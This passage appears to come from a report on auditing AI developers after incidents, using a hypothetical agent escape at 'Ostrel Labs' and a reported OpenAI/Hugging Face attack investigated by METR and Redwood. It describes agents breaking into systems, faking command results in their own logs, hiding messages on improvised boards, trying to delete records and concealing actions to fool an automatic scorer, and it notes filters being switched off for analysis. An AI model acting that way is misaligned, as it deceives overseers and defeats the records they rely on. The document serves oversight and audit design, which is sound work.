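A large outside host may refuse to change its standard contract for one customer, and smaller developers will have little bargaining power. But the biggest hosts already accept DORA's inspection rights in contracts with European banks, so they can't easily claim that such terms are unworkable. A developer that spends billions of dollars a year on computing is well placed to ask for the same rights.

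The clause can also help in a later lawsuit. If the contract with each holder also lets Ostrel Labs collect the records on the auditor's behalf, Ostrel Labs would control them even under the Ninth Circuit's test, and a court could order it to produce them. Some developers may resist the clause because it would take away their argument that the records belong to someone else.

Ostrel should sign these terms before anything goes wrong. If they had been in force in January, Ostrel Cloud would have had to keep the network records from March. Terms signed in August would cover only the records Ostrel Cloud hadn't yet deleted.

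## Checking that the material handed over is complete and genuine

Suppose Ostrel Labs hands its auditor 100,000 agent transcripts from March, the checkpoint that the escaped agent ran on and a folder of monitoring alerts. The auditor must check whether anything is missing and whether a person or an agent has altered the files. Reading the files rarely settles this, because the remaining transcripts usually don't show that one is missing. The auditor needs to compare the delivery with another source, such as a list made beforehand, a fingerprint of the files, a bill, another company's log or an engineer's memory.

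### Listing the log systems

Before requesting any records, the auditor asks Ostrel to list every system that writes them. For each system, the list should state what it records, who runs it, how soon it deletes entries, who can edit them and how many it writes on a typical day. The daily count is especially useful for spotting missing entries. If the monitoring system normally writes about 40,000 entries a day but the delivery contains 22,000 for 9 March, the auditor can ask about the shortfall without knowing what happened that day.

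The list should also cover places where agents can leave traces that nobody planned to keep. In the Hugging Face incident, the agents wrote their messages into the cache of a service for installing software. A list of OpenAI's official logs might well have left out that cache.

### The preservation notice

Compiling the list takes time, and some logs may expire in the meantime. The auditor should therefore send a preservation notice at once and name particular systems later. *The first 72 hours after a frontier AI incident*, a forum post, points out that in the first hours the developer has the fastest access to the evidence and is under heavy pressure to produce a coherent story.

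The Iowa Attorney General (2026) and 14 other state attorneys general sent OpenAI a notice of this kind on 3 August, 13 days after the company disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack. They asked it to preserve eleven categories of material, covering the attack, the unreleased model, earlier break-ins by OpenAI's agents, staff complaints about safeguards and who knew about any of this. They also warned of court sanctions if evidence was lost and told OpenAI not to punish whistleblowers.

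The attorneys general were right to include earlier incidents and complaints, which a company might otherwise treat as irrelevant. But they asked for "all materials relating in any way" to each subject, and an engineer can't tell from that phrase which automatic deletion to switch off. A notice to Ostrel should name the systems. It should also tell Ostrel to copy the disks of any compromised machine before rebuilding it, and to keep the checkpoint, the agent's tools, the test environment and the decryption keys.

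### Fingerprints of files and checkpoints

The hashes that identify software in an enclave work for any file. Ostrel can compute a hash of each transcript on the day it makes the preservation copy and send the hashes to the auditor. The hashes don't reveal what is in the transcripts, so Ostrel can send them before the two sides have agreed on access. When the files arrive months later, the auditor computes the hashes again, and any file that has been changed won't match its original hash.

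For a log that keeps growing, Ostrel can link the hashes:

hₙ = H(hₙ₋₁, rₙ)

Here rₙ is the newest record and hₙ₋₁ is the hash that covers all the earlier ones. Deleting a record from the middle changes every later hash. If Ostrel sends the latest hash to the auditor each evening, it can't change an earlier day's records without the auditor being able to detect it.

A matching hash shows only that a file hasn't changed since the hash was computed. It doesn't protect against records that were false from the start, as some of OpenAI's were. METR found at least 96 transcripts, more than 7 per cent of those it reviewed, in which an agent had faked the result of a command. These were small, obvious experiments, but METR couldn't rule out subtler cases. In October 2026 it argued that developers should treat the tools that record agents' behaviour as security-critical infrastructure, according to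 the summary in METR's *Updates*. At Ostrel, this would mean at least preventing agents from writing to the logs that record them.

Checkpoints need extra care because the same weights saved in another file format, or with less precise numbers, have a different hash. A mismatch is therefore a reason to ask questions, not proof of fraud. Ostrel can show the auditor the program that converted the file and let them rerun it.

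### Bills and other companies' logs

Computing bills can reveal a training run that the developer left out. Suppose the runs in the records Ostrel Labs handed over used 410,000 chip-hours in March, but Ostrel Cloud billed it for 460,000. Idle machines and failed jobs may account for the missing 50,000, about 11 per cent of the bill, so the auditor asks for a list of the jobs that used them.

Checking the computing bill won't reveal a missing transcript, because one agent uses too little computing to stand out. Network records are better for that. If Ostrel Cloud recorded a connection to an outside website at 02:14 and no transcript covers that minute, the auditor knows that something is missing and what time it should cover.

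The victim of an attack may have records too. Hugging Face logged more than 17,000 attack events, according to The Record. An auditor could try to match each event to an OpenAI agent's transcript, and events without a match would suggest that some agents' transcripts were missing. METR relied on timelines from Hugging Face and OpenAI for some technical details of the attack, because its own work was about the agents' behaviour.

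### Questions for the staff

Engineers often know about records that nobody thought to list. The auditor can ask several engineers separately which screen they opened when the alert arrived, which log they would check first and whether anyone has since rebuilt a machine. If one of them mentions a dashboard that isn't on the list, the auditor knows the list is incomplete.

METR and Redwood spoke to nine OpenAI researchers, partly to learn how the company had put together the datasets. Several also said the models had tended to improvise message boards since at least May. The period OpenAI had set for the investigation began on 26 June, so records from that period alone wouldn't have revealed the earlier behaviour.

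### Whether the supplied model is the one on sale

A developer could give the auditor a well-behaved model and sell a different one. The two models can also differ unintentionally if the developer updates its product during the audit. The most direct check is to compare the hash of the supplied weights with the hash of the weights on the servers that handle customer requests.

If Ostrel won't allow that, the auditor can buy the product through an ordinary account that Ostrel can't link to the audit, and put the same questions to both versions. Even identical models can word their answers differently because their output is partly random, so the auditor compares rates, such as how often each version refuses. Suppose the supplied version refuses 60 of 300 questions and the public version refuses 90. Two identical models would differ by at least that much in only about 1 in 200 comparisons.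 A filter or a standing instruction could still explain the difference, so the auditor also needs the settings of both versions.

Matching answers are weaker evidence, because a developer that expects the test can substitute answers. In Goyal and colleagues' experiment, a probe that used only the model's predictions could not detect such substitutions. Repeating the comparison on unannounced days after the audit makes the substitution harder to keep up.

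### How many transcripts to read

The auditor can't read 100,000 transcripts and may want to take a random sample. If the auditor reads n of them and finds no escape, the highest escape rate that is still plausible, with 95 per cent confidence, is the p that solves this equation:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

If an auditor reads n transcripts and finds no escapes, the escape rate is probably below about 3/n. For 300 transcripts, that limit is 1 per cent, which would still allow up to 1,000 escapes in a set of 100,000.

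If instead only five of the 100,000 transcripts matter, a random sample of 3,000 has a 97 per cent chance of missing any given one and about an 86 per cent chance (0.97⁵) of missing all five. The auditor therefore has only about a 14 per cent chance of seeing at least one. To raise that to 95 per cent, the auditor would have to read about 45,000 transcripts.

Random samples are good for estimating how common something is, but to find rare events the auditor has to search every transcript for likely signs, such as outside web addresses, commands aimed at the logging system, or activity at times when network records show a connection. The auditor can then read a random sample of the unflagged transcripts to get an idea of what the search misses.

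These figures apply only to the set the auditor sampled. If Ostrel removed the five transcripts before delivery, the auditor would not find them even by reading the whole set.

### What METR and Redwood received from OpenAI

The Hugging Face investigation tested these ideas on real material. On 29 July 2026 METR, Redwood Research and OpenAI agreed on seven questions:

1. Which models took part, and were they for internal use, testing or release?
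2. What instructions did the agents have?
3. What did they do, and in what order?
4. How did their reasoning develop?
5. Did they try to conceal their actions?
6. Did they work together?
7. Did the design of the hacking test contribute?

The three investigators began with about 80 transcripts and a partial reconstruction of the agents' message board. They asked for more and got another 200 or so transcripts. They then got the full set of board messages late on the last day of the first visit. OpenAI had selected the transcripts by searching for signs of the break-in, such as Hugging Face's web address.

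On the second visit, the investigators tested how complete this set of transcripts was. They drew 100 board messages at random and searched the transcripts for the agent that had written each one. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack, and the investigators could find the writer of only three. OpenAI searched further and found six. It then repeated the test on about 300 messages concerning the attack, and the result suggested that the transcripts held roughly 30 per cent of the relevant activity.

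The test worked because the board and the transcripts were separate records of the same events. With only the transcripts, the investigators could not easily have discovered that most of the activity was missing.

The investigators had already proposed a broader set of data on 3 August. OpenAI preferred to go ahead with the existing data and let them describe the gaps, because rebuilding the full record would take substantial time. After the test, OpenAI supplied about 1,200 more transcripts, some of which the investigators already had. This time it followed a simple rule that the investigators could check, and included every test transcript from 7 to 13 July that mentioned the board.

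The investigators repeated the test with 100 new messages. They traced 93 to the exact action that had produced them and six more only to an agent, but could not identify the writer of the remaining one. METR concluded that the agents in its set were responsible for "well over 95%" of the board's activity. The sample by itself supports a slightly weaker claim, since one untraced message in 100 is compatible with a true rate of nearly 5 per cent. METR also estimated that the transcripts contained only a little over 90 per cent of the activity, because some ended early and others lost stretches when an agent's container (its sealed working environment) reset.

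The better data changed the findings. On the third visit, the investigators learned for the first time that agents had successfully faked command results, and they could finally follow the large joint projects from beginning to end.

### What they could not verify

OpenAI copied the message board on 20 July. By 19 July, agents had gained administrator rights on the system that hosted it, so they might have been able to delete messages. METR saw agents try to do this before 14 July without success, but it had no transcripts from the following days. METR thought serious tampering unlikely but said it couldn't rule it out.

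The record from before 7 July is even less complete. METR saw no messages from 26 June to 6 July and only one transcript from that time, and OpenAI assured it that nothing critical was missing. METR reports that OpenAI switched to a fresh copy of the software service on 6 July, which by OpenAI's account erased the earlier messages. OpenAI wrote in its technical report on the incident that it had taken the compromised service offline on 5 July and preserved its storage. Both statements can be true if the old messages are still on the preserved disks, so a later auditor should ask for those disks.

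The transcripts also lacked times for individual actions. METR estimated them from moments when an agent happened to see a clock, then asked OpenAI for the true times of 20 actions. The estimates were correct to within a few minutes. A spot check like this takes the developer little work, but this one relied on times that OpenAI itself supplied.

The investigators also couldn't query the main model in the attack or check OpenAI's account of the incident, which they hadn't seen before they published. OpenAI says it hired outside advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, to validate its key findings.

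Readers can now compare the two accounts. For example, METR describes an agent finding two working Hugging Face logins, while OpenAI counts 14. They may be counting different things, but an auditor should ask about this sort of difference.

### Relying on AI agents to read the logs

The AI agents that did most of the reading ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a public OpenAI model that also powered about 5 per cent of the agents in the attack. The reading agents wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis. One missed a large amount of data while preparing a chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. Ryan Greenblatt, the Redwood investigator, wrote that their output was "often missing key details, wrong, overconfident, or really hard to understand", as Mother Jones reports.

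They also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agents they were reading about. In one case, an agent had submitted a malicious change to Hugging Face's code with a harmless-sounding description, and the analysis didn't make clear that this was deceptive. METR noticed no deliberate lies but wasn't confident that it would have detected them.

Readers who discussed *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior* on the forum LessWrong thought this was the most worrying part of the method. One argued that it would fail completely if the models were conspiring. Others asked why the investigators hadn't used another company's model, or one with public weights, whose internals researchers can examine. Using a different model seems a sensible precaution, although it can share the same blind spots.

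Safety filters limit which models can be used for analysis. According to The Record, Hugging Face staff first tried commercial models, but the filters blocked the analysis of attack commands, so the staff switched to a model they could run themselves. METR had the same problem until OpenAI turned the filters off.

To measure how much the AI readers miss, an auditor can mix in transcripts whose contents it knows. If Ostrel's auditor hides 20 staged escapes among the real transcripts and the readers find 16, they probably miss about a fifth of similar cases. This takes far less work than checking everything by hand, but staged escapes may be easier to spot than real ones.

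### What they concluded

The investigators traced the attack to the agents' attempts to fool the automatic scorer. The agents aimed most of their concealment at the scorer and only rarely seemed motivated to deceive people. The investigators also searched for agents that thought of alerting a human and found between three and six, but none of them alerted anyone.

One of the redactions OpenAI acknowledged concerns how it trained and used the main model. OpenAI also commented on structure, emphasis and tone, and the investigators made some changes in response. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) called the investigation incomplete and limited in scope, and Senator Richard Blumenthal (2026) wrote to OpenAI that he was troubled by reports that it had restricted independent auditing.

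### What METR had proposed in July

On 28 July, one day before the agreement, METR published its own view of what a proper investigation involves. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* describes the access METR wanted.

| METR's proposal | What OpenAI granted |
|---|---|
| Run every model involved and try to reproduce the behaviour | GPT-5.6 Sol, used to analyse the data; no queries to the main model |
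| Complete transcripts, or the environments needed to reconstruct the incident | About 1,300 transcripts, virtually all from 7 July or later |
| Interviews with staff | Conversations with nine researchers |
| Searches of the training data for similar incidents | None; the behaviour's origin in training was out of scope |
| Ideally, experiments that remove parts of the training data to see what changes | None |
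| An assessment of whether the planned fixes address the causes | None; out of scope |
| Weeks or months for a full investigation | Six days on site |

METR's proposal allowed for narrower first investigations that give the public basic facts quickly, and this investigation did that well. It covered much of what METR wanted to know about the agents' behaviour but almost nothing about what caused it. To study the causes, outsiders could still ask OpenAI for the training records and for access to the deactivated model on an isolated machine.

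A narrow investigation can also be treated as a substitute for a broader one. Congressman Greg Casar asked OpenAI for logs of several incidents, then complained that it had failed to release them and had pointed him to its own publications and to METR and Redwood's work. METR's investigators had read many of the logs, but their report doesn't give Casar access to them, and it covers only the questions and dates OpenAI had agreed to.

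### Wording a conclusion when access was partial

An auditor can make it harder for a company to quote a finding without its limits by putting both in the same paragraph. "We found no evidence of other escapes" is a poor conclusion because it would be equally true if the auditor had read only three transcripts. The reader needs to know what the auditor looked for, in which records, and how likely the search was to find it if it was there.

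Separating what the auditor checked from what the developer promised also helps readers decide how much to rely on the developer's word. METR, for example, writes that OpenAI "attested" that the transcripts were unredacted, and adds that METR itself noticed no sign of redaction.

An audit report should include a separate statement on whether the developer redacted anything important to the report's conclusions. At the top of its report on four AI companies, METR wrote that, except where noted, the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions. The Hugging Face report opens with almost the same sentence. An auditor should secure the right to make or withhold this statement before seeing any material. If the statement were missing, readers would then know to be cautious, even if the auditor couldn't explain what had been removed.

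Financial auditors have standard ways to report incomplete evidence. If the gap could matter but affects only part of the accounts, they give a qualified opinion that names the exception. If it could affect the accounts as a whole, they decline to give an opinion. Ostrel's auditor could do the same for each claim. Two days of missing network records might justify a qualified opinion. If Ostrel selected the transcripts by an undisclosed method, the auditor would have reason to give no opinion on how often its agents escape.

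For the March escape, the auditor might write:

> Ostrel Labs gave us 100,000 agent transcripts, which it says are all the transcripts from March. We compared them with Ostrel Cloud's network records and found no transcript for two of the 61 outside connections. We searched every transcript for signs of an escape and found one case. Our search found 16 of 20 staged escapes, so we may have missed others. Ostrel did not let us run the March checkpoint or see records from February, so we give no opinion on whether the model would escape again or had done so before.

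If Ostrel asks the auditor to move the last three sentences to an appendix, the auditor should refuse, because without them a reader would reasonably take "one case" to be the total.

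## Enforcing access when a developer or related company obstructs

Ostrel Labs didn't let its auditor run the March checkpoint or read the records from February. A private auditor in that position can do little more than make the refusal known. If the AI Office orders access to the checkpoint within 10 working days and Ostrel Labs provides neither a login nor an explanation by the deadline, the European Commission can fine the company. An American court can make a company pay for every day it disobeys an order.

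### When the auditor has no legal power

The auditor can start with a dated letter that lists the missing records and the conclusion that depends on each, and sets a deadline. If Ostrel doesn't respond, the auditor can go to its board, or to an arbitrator if the contract provides for one. After that, the auditor can qualify or withhold its opinion, as a financial auditor would.

An auditor's threat to withhold its opinion is weaker here than in accounting. A company that sells shares to the American public must file audited accounts, so a withheld opinion can cut it off from investors. No comparable rule stops Ostrel from selling a model on which its auditor gave no opinion. Illinois requires an audit but not a favourable one, although a bad report could lead the attorney general to investigate.

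The auditor might prefer to tell an authority about the refusal, but its duty of confidentiality may forbid this. American securities law has a procedure for financial auditors that would adapt well to AI audits. If an auditor finds a serious illegal act and management doesn't deal with it, the auditor reports to the board. The board then has one business day to tell the Securities and Exchange Commission. If it doesn't, the auditor must send the Commission its report, whether or not it resigns.

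An AI audit contract could include a similar clause. For example, if Ostrel withheld a record for more than 15 working days, the auditor could tell the AI Office or a state attorney general which record was missing, without disclosing anything confidential. The authority could then demand the record under its own powers.

### The Commission's route to a fine

The Implementing Regulation sets out most of the steps between a missed deadline and a fine.

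1. The Commission opens proceedings against the provider. It can keep requesting information and access before and after it does this.
2. It sends the provider its preliminary findings, and the provider can then ask to see the evidence.
3. The provider has at least 21 days to reply in writing, in no more than 50 pages plus supporting documents.
4. The Commission adopts a decision imposing a fine, or closes the case.
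5. The provider can challenge the fine in the EU courts, which can cancel it, reduce it or increase it.

Ostrel would find it hard to escape a fine by delaying. The Commission has five years to impose one, and if Ostrel keeps refusing, that period starts only when the refusal ends. Under the European Commission's published rules, each new request for information or access restarts the five years, up to a limit of ten years in total, and a pending court case extends that limit. The Commission could also reopen the case if it had closed it because Ostrel gave it misleading information.

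### Four failures with one ceiling

The European Commission's *Article 101* page gives the current text of the AI Act's rule on fines for model providers. The Commission can fine a provider that intentionally or negligently does any of the following:

- breaks the relevant rules of the Act
- fails to answer a request for documents or information, or gives an incorrect, incomplete or misleading answer
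- fails to carry out a measure that the Commission has requested, such as withdrawing a model
- fails to give the Commission access to a model for an evaluation

The maximum fine for all four is 3 per cent of the provider's worldwide turnover in the previous financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. Christoph gives a lower maximum of 1 per cent or €7.5 million for refusing information or access, but the Article contains no such limit. A lower maximum for refusals would give a company that had broken the Act a reason to hide the evidence and accept the smaller fine.

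Negligence is enough for a fine, so Ostrel Labs could face one for a careless search that missed half its alerts. The Commission must consider how serious the failure was, how long it lasted, and any commitments under the Code of Practice.

Article 101 covers only providers, so the Commission could not use it to fine Ostrel Cloud for deleting its network records. To fine Ostrel Labs, the Commission would have to show that Ostrel Labs had itself done something wrong, such as sending an incomplete answer when it could have obtained those records in time.

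### The missing daily penalty

A periodic penalty payment grows each day until a company complies. It is well suited to cases where a company refuses access, because a company that has already paid a one-time fine has less reason to open its files.

The Implementing Regulation mentions these payments several times in its rules on time limits, and Article 101 refers to "the fine or periodic penalty payment" when it explains how to set the amount. But the sentence in Article 101 that empowers the Commission covers only fines. The Implementing Regulation can't fill the gap, since it only lays down procedures for powers that the Act already grants. Anyone at Ostrel who reads only the time limits could wrongly think that the company faces a daily penalty for withholding its model.

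In July 2026, EU legislators added daily penalty payments to the rules for AI systems, the products built on models, through an amending law called the Digital Omnibus. Under *Article 75c*, the AI Office can impose these payments on a company that resists an investigation, an inspection or a binding request for information.

The cap is 5 per cent of average daily income or worldwide turnover for each day. The drafting is clumsy, but the sensible reading is 5 per cent of an average day's turnover. For a company with €4 billion a year, that comes to about €548,000 a day. At the maximum rate, it takes 219 days for a daily penalty to reach 3 per cent of annual turnover, whatever the company's size:

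(0.03 × 365) / 0.05 = 219

The AI Office supervises a system when the same company, or companies in the same undertaking, developed both the system and its model. An undertaking is, in EU law, a business that acts as one economic unit, even if it consists of several companies. For these systems, the text on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, also lets officials enter business premises in the EU, copy records, question staff and seal rooms. They can order a company to keep its documents, and call on the police if someone obstructs them.

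If Ostrel Ireland sold an assistant built on Ostrel's model, the AI Office could inspect the company's Dublin premises when it needed to check whether the assistant complied with the Act. It could also use what it found for other purposes under the Act, arguably including a case about the model. But the inspectors couldn't enter the American laboratory, and a court might object if they had used the assistant merely as an excuse to search for evidence about the March escape.

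### Interim measures

Under Article 5(3) of the Implementing Regulation, the Commission can order urgent measures, including keeping a model off the market, before it opens proceedings. It must find prima facie that the provider has broken the Act, meaning that the evidence points to a breach but doesn't settle the matter. It must also show urgency because of a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest the Act protects.

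A missed deadline alone wouldn't meet this test. The Commission would have a much better case if Ostrel was about to sell the same model to hospitals and the transcripts showed that Ostrel's agent could escape again. The wording doesn't limit the measures to a sales ban, so the Commission could try to order Ostrel to preserve the checkpoint. It would still have to show that losing the checkpoint could lead to serious damage, for example because nobody could fix the fault without it.

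Ostrel could also argue that the Commission had no right to give itself this power. The main competition legislation and the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms, themselves provide for interim measures. The AI Act's rules on general-purpose models don't, and Article 101 authorises the Commission only to adopt "detailed arrangements and procedural safeguards" for proceedings. An order that stops sales before proceedings have begun is hard to describe as either. The objection is serious, and the EU courts would probably have to resolve it the first time the Commission used Article 5(3) against a major developer.

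### Whose turnover counts

Suppose that Ostrel Labs has an annual turnover of €4 billion, while the whole of Ostrel Group has €200 billion.

| Turnover used | 3 per cent | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|
| Ostrel Labs, €4 billion | €120 million | €120 million |
| Ostrel Group, €200 billion | €6 billion | €6 billion |
| Ostrel Labs if it licensed its models cheaply to affiliates, €60 million | €1.8 million | €15 million |

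The ceiling is fifty times higher if the group's turnover counts. Article 101 refers to providers and "their" turnover, which most naturally means the turnover of the company that provides the model. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #11*, a law firm's guide, describes the ceiling as 3 per cent of "group turnover", but the Article doesn't use the word "group".

The argument for counting the group comes from competition law, mainly the European Court of Justice's *Judgment of the Court (Third Chamber)* (2009) in Case C-97/08 P, known as *Akzo Nobel*. Four subsidiaries of the Dutch chemicals company Akzo Nobel had joined a cartel, but their parent hadn't taken part. The Commission fined the subsidiaries €20.99 million and held the parent jointly liable, as Soulier Avocats' *Joint and several liability of parent companies for infringements of competition rules* explains.

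The court upheld this because the parent and its subsidiaries formed a single economic unit. According to European Sources Online, the Commission can presume without further evidence that a parent has a decisive influence on the commercial policy of a subsidiary it wholly owns. The parent can rebut the presumption by showing that the subsidiary decided its market conduct independently. The same presumption applies to a parent that owns almost all of a subsidiary, according to a Court of Justice of the European Union press release on a later group of cartel cases.

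*A Warning for Corporate Parents in the EU's Akzo Nobel Case*, by the American law firm Constantine Cannon, contrasts the ruling with the American presumption that a parent company is separate from its subsidiaries and not liable for what they do.

*Akzo Nobel* raises two questions for AI law that can have different answers. One is whether the group's turnover sets the maximum fine, and the other is whether the parent company has to pay. In data protection law, the Court of Justice has ruled that the turnover of the whole undertaking sets the maximum, even when the authority fines only one company in it. That ruling was easier to reach because the General Data Protection Regulation explicitly ties its fines to the undertaking and refers to the competition rules.

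Article 101 of the AI Act has no such reference. The Digital Omnibus makes things harder for the Commission, because it distinguishes between systems from "the same provider" and those from several providers in the same undertaking. If "provider" meant the whole undertaking, the second category would be unnecessary. Ostrel could add that a law must clearly define a penalty before anyone can impose it.

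The Commission would reply that Article 101 requires fines to be dissuasive, and that a group could otherwise reduce its potential fine by putting its laboratory in a company with little revenue. That is a good policy reason to count the group's turnover, but Ostrel's reading fits the Act's wording better. Unless a court decides otherwise, *Akzo Nobel* is only an analogy, and €120 million is the safer figure for Ostrel Labs.

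The Commission might avoid the dispute if Ostrel Group is itself a provider. The Act's definition includes a company that has another company develop a model and markets it under its own name, so the name in the contracts and on the product could matter a great deal. The question also affects real developers very differently. OpenAI and Anthropic have no parent company much larger than themselves, whereas Google DeepMind belongs to Alphabet, for which Christoph calculates a maximum fine of more than €9 billion.

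### The deleted WhatsApp messages

The Commission has fined companies for obstruction in competition cases. In March 2023 its inspectors arrived unannounced at International Flavors & Fragrances (IFF), an American maker of scents and flavourings, to look for evidence of a cartel. After learning of the inspection, a senior employee deleted WhatsApp messages exchanged with a competitor.

While examining his phone, the inspectors noticed that messages had been deleted. IFF admitted what had happened and helped recover them. In June 2024 the Commission fined the parent company and its French subsidiary €15.9 million. It had considered a fine of 0.3 per cent of IFF's turnover appropriate, but halved it because the company cooperated. The legal maximum was 1 per cent.

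If Ostrel Labs were fined at the same rate as IFF, it would owe €6 million, far below its ceiling of €120 million. IFF was fined for one employee's act, which the company quickly helped to undo, so a long, deliberate refusal by Ostrel's management should bring a much larger fine. Even so, the IFF case is a reason not to treat the maximum as the likely fine.

The inspectors also caught the deletion because they were in the building and had the phone. The AI Office can't make such a visit under its powers over models, so if an Ostrel manager deleted messages about the March escape, the Office might never find out unless a colleague or other records revealed it.

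### The fine on X

In December 2025 the Commission fined the social network X €120 million under the DSA, partly over researchers' access to its public data. The Act requires very large platforms to give qualified researchers this access, and the Commission found that X's terms of service and application process unnecessarily obstructed it. The fine also covered X's misleading blue checkmarks and inadequate archive of advertisements.

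The Commission took two years to reach a decision in the X case. It opened proceedings in December 2023, sent preliminary findings in July 2024 and issued its decision in December 2025. Under the DSA, it could then threaten X with daily penalties for not complying. A similar delay at Ostrel would mean a decision in 2028, when customers might have already stopped using the model.

The Commission's announcement of its €120 million fine on X doesn't establish that X's parent or sister companies are liable, so the fine is not reliable proof that the Commission can make a whole group pay. Press reports in 2024 had suggested that the Commission might count the revenue of other large companies Elon Musk controls when it set the fine, but it announced the decision as a fine on X alone.

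### Contempt of court in the United States

A company that ignores a demand from the FTC or a state attorney general usually faces no fine until a judge has ordered it to comply. If it disobeys that order, the judge can hold it in contempt of court and impose a fine that grows until it obeys. A judge can also jail a person who refuses to carry out an order.

Twitter, as X was then called, learned how fast such fines can grow. In early 2023 a federal court ordered it to give prosecutors data from Donald Trump's account under a search warrant. Twitter held the data back while it challenged an order that forbade it to tell Trump about the warrant. The judge set a fine of $50,000 for the first day, to double every day after that. Twitter complied three days late and paid $350,000, and an appeals court upheld the penalty. With doubling, the total after n days is:

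$50,000 × (2ⁿ − 1)

After ten days, Twitter would have owed about $51 million. A flat $50,000 a day would have cost it $18 million in a year, which a large company might pay to keep a secret.

Congress set a much weaker penalty for companies that don't file the special reports the FTC can demand for its industry studies. It was originally $100 a day, and inflation adjustments have raised it to roughly $700. That would put little pressure on an AI developer, so the FTC's main leverage is a court order.

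### When evidence has disappeared

Contempt fines can't restore a deleted file, but a judge in a federal lawsuit can compensate for the loss through an adverse inference, which allows the judge or jury to assume that the missing material would have hurt the party that lost it.

A judge can order a remedy for lost electronic records only if the party that lost them had a duty to preserve them because it was in a lawsuit or should have expected one, it failed to take reasonable steps to preserve them, and nobody can restore or replace them. The judge can allow an adverse inference only if the party meant to deprive its opponent of the evidence. If the party was merely careless, the judge can order smaller remedies, such as letting the opponent tell the jury what happened.

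Two judges responded differently to Google's failure to preserve internal chats, many of which were deleted after 24 hours unless an employee turned history on. In a lawsuit over the company's app store, Judge James Donato found that Google had failed to preserve chats, and he let the jury assume that the missing chats would have been unfavourable to Google. The jury decided against Google in December 2023. In the government's case over Google's search business, Judge Amit Mehta criticised the same practice but declined to impose sanctions.

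In a lawsuit over the March escape, a judge's view might depend on whether Ostrel left automatic deletion running after it received a preservation notice. If it did, a plaintiff could argue that this was deliberate, and Ostrel would answer that someone forgot. The plaintiff would then want to know who received the notice and whether anyone had asked the engineers to turn deletion off.

### Criminal obstruction

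Someone who destroys or falsifies a record to obstruct a federal investigation can go to prison for up to 20 years. This offence, which Congress created in 2002 after Arthur Andersen's staff shredded Enron documents, can apply before an investigation formally begins. Corruptly obstructing an agency's pending proceeding carries up to five years in prison, as does lying to federal officials about a material fact.

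The closest case to a hidden AI incident is Uber's concealment of a data breach. In 2016 its security chief, Joseph Sullivan, testified to the FTC about the company's data security. Ten days later he learned that hackers had stolen data on about 57 million passengers and drivers. He didn't tell the FTC, and he arranged to pay the hackers $100,000 and had them sign agreements falsely stating that they had taken no data. In 2022 a jury convicted him of obstructing the FTC's proceedings and concealing a crime. He received three years' probation and a $50,000 fine, and an appeals court upheld the conviction in 2025.

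An Ostrel manager who hid the March escape during an FTC inquiry into the company's testing could face a similar charge. Sullivan avoided prison, but a manager may fear a criminal conviction more than a fine that the company pays. Prosecutors would have to prove what the manager knew and intended, which is much harder than proving a missed deadline.

These offences protect official proceedings. Lying to a private auditor may be only a breach of contract, unless the lie is part of a fraud or also misleads an authority. Securities rules prohibit a listed company's directors and officers from misleading its auditors, and legislators could write the same rule for AI audits.

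### Penalties in California and Illinois

Under California's SB 53, the attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation from a large frontier developer. That maximum is about two hours' revenue for a company with an annual turnover of €4 billion. Violations include failing to publish a required document, failing to report an incident, making a prohibited false statement and breaking the developer's own safety framework.

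SB 53 doesn't require audits, so turning an auditor away doesn't by itself violate it. But a developer's safety framework must describe how the developer uses outside parties to assess catastrophic risks. If the framework promised an auditor a month with each new model and the developer allowed only five days, the attorney general could seek a penalty for the broken promise. This also gives cautious developers a reason to promise less.

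Illinois's SB 315 penalises a developer that never has its audit done, but doesn't list withholding records from the auditor as a separate violation. The legislature could add a penalty for each day a developer withholds a record after the auditor requests it in writing.

| Who wants the record | What follows a refusal | Most severe consequence | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private auditor | A letter, an appeal to the board or an arbitrator, then a qualified opinion or none | A report to an authority, if the contract allows it | Ostrel can keep selling the model |
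| European Commission | Proceedings, preliminary findings and at least 21 days to reply | A fine of up to 3 per cent of turnover or €15 million, or withdrawal of the model | No daily penalty for withholding a model |
| FTC | A petition to a federal court | Escalating contempt fines; prosecution for destroying or hiding evidence | Months can pass before a judge gives an order |
| State attorney general | A petition to a state court, or a lawsuit | Contempt fines and court-ordered changes to the company's conduct | Low penalties under the AI safety laws |

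### The dismissed OpenAI researchers

A developer can also restrict access by making its staff afraid to talk. Critics suspect that OpenAI did this when it dismissed the safety researchers Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang around the start of October 2026. OpenAI denies it, and the public evidence doesn't show who is right.

Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, which carries a Wall Street Journal report, has the fullest account. After a news story about the design of OpenAI's model Astra, the company began looking for the source of a leak. Its security staff asked the three researchers to unlock their personal phones and found that some had used disappearing messages in chats with Ryan Greenblatt, who had worked on METR's Hugging Face investigation. OpenAI dismissed the three researchers a week later.

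OpenAI first said that the three safety researchers it fired had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures", according to The Standard's *OpenAI says three staffers fired for mishandling 'sensitive' info*. On 9 October it added that its investigation had found a breach of trust going beyond what the researchers had described, but it gave no details of the breach. The statement, reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, also says that OpenAI has never dismissed anyone for raising concerns.

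The researchers deny sharing confidential information with anyone outside the company, and Greenblatt denies leaking any to reporters. Korbak was OpenAI's main technical contact for METR during the investigation. In a post reproduced in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers, cites ‘significant breach of* (2026), he wrote that a manager told him orally that he was fired for how he communicated with METR, but didn't specify what he had said or when.

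Balesni had given Greenblatt a proposal for keeping models' reasoning readable. He told the Journal that OpenAI had authorised him to discuss it and that he had removed company secrets first. He believes OpenAI dismissed the three researchers for putting safety ahead of its commercial interests, according to the Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

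OpenAI's reason for dismissing Wang is unclear. She was told that she had repeatedly accessed an executive's email. She replied that she had asked the company to remove her access almost a year earlier, and that she had opened a sensitive message by mistake and reported it at once. OpenAI told the Journal that it had no problem with the access itself.

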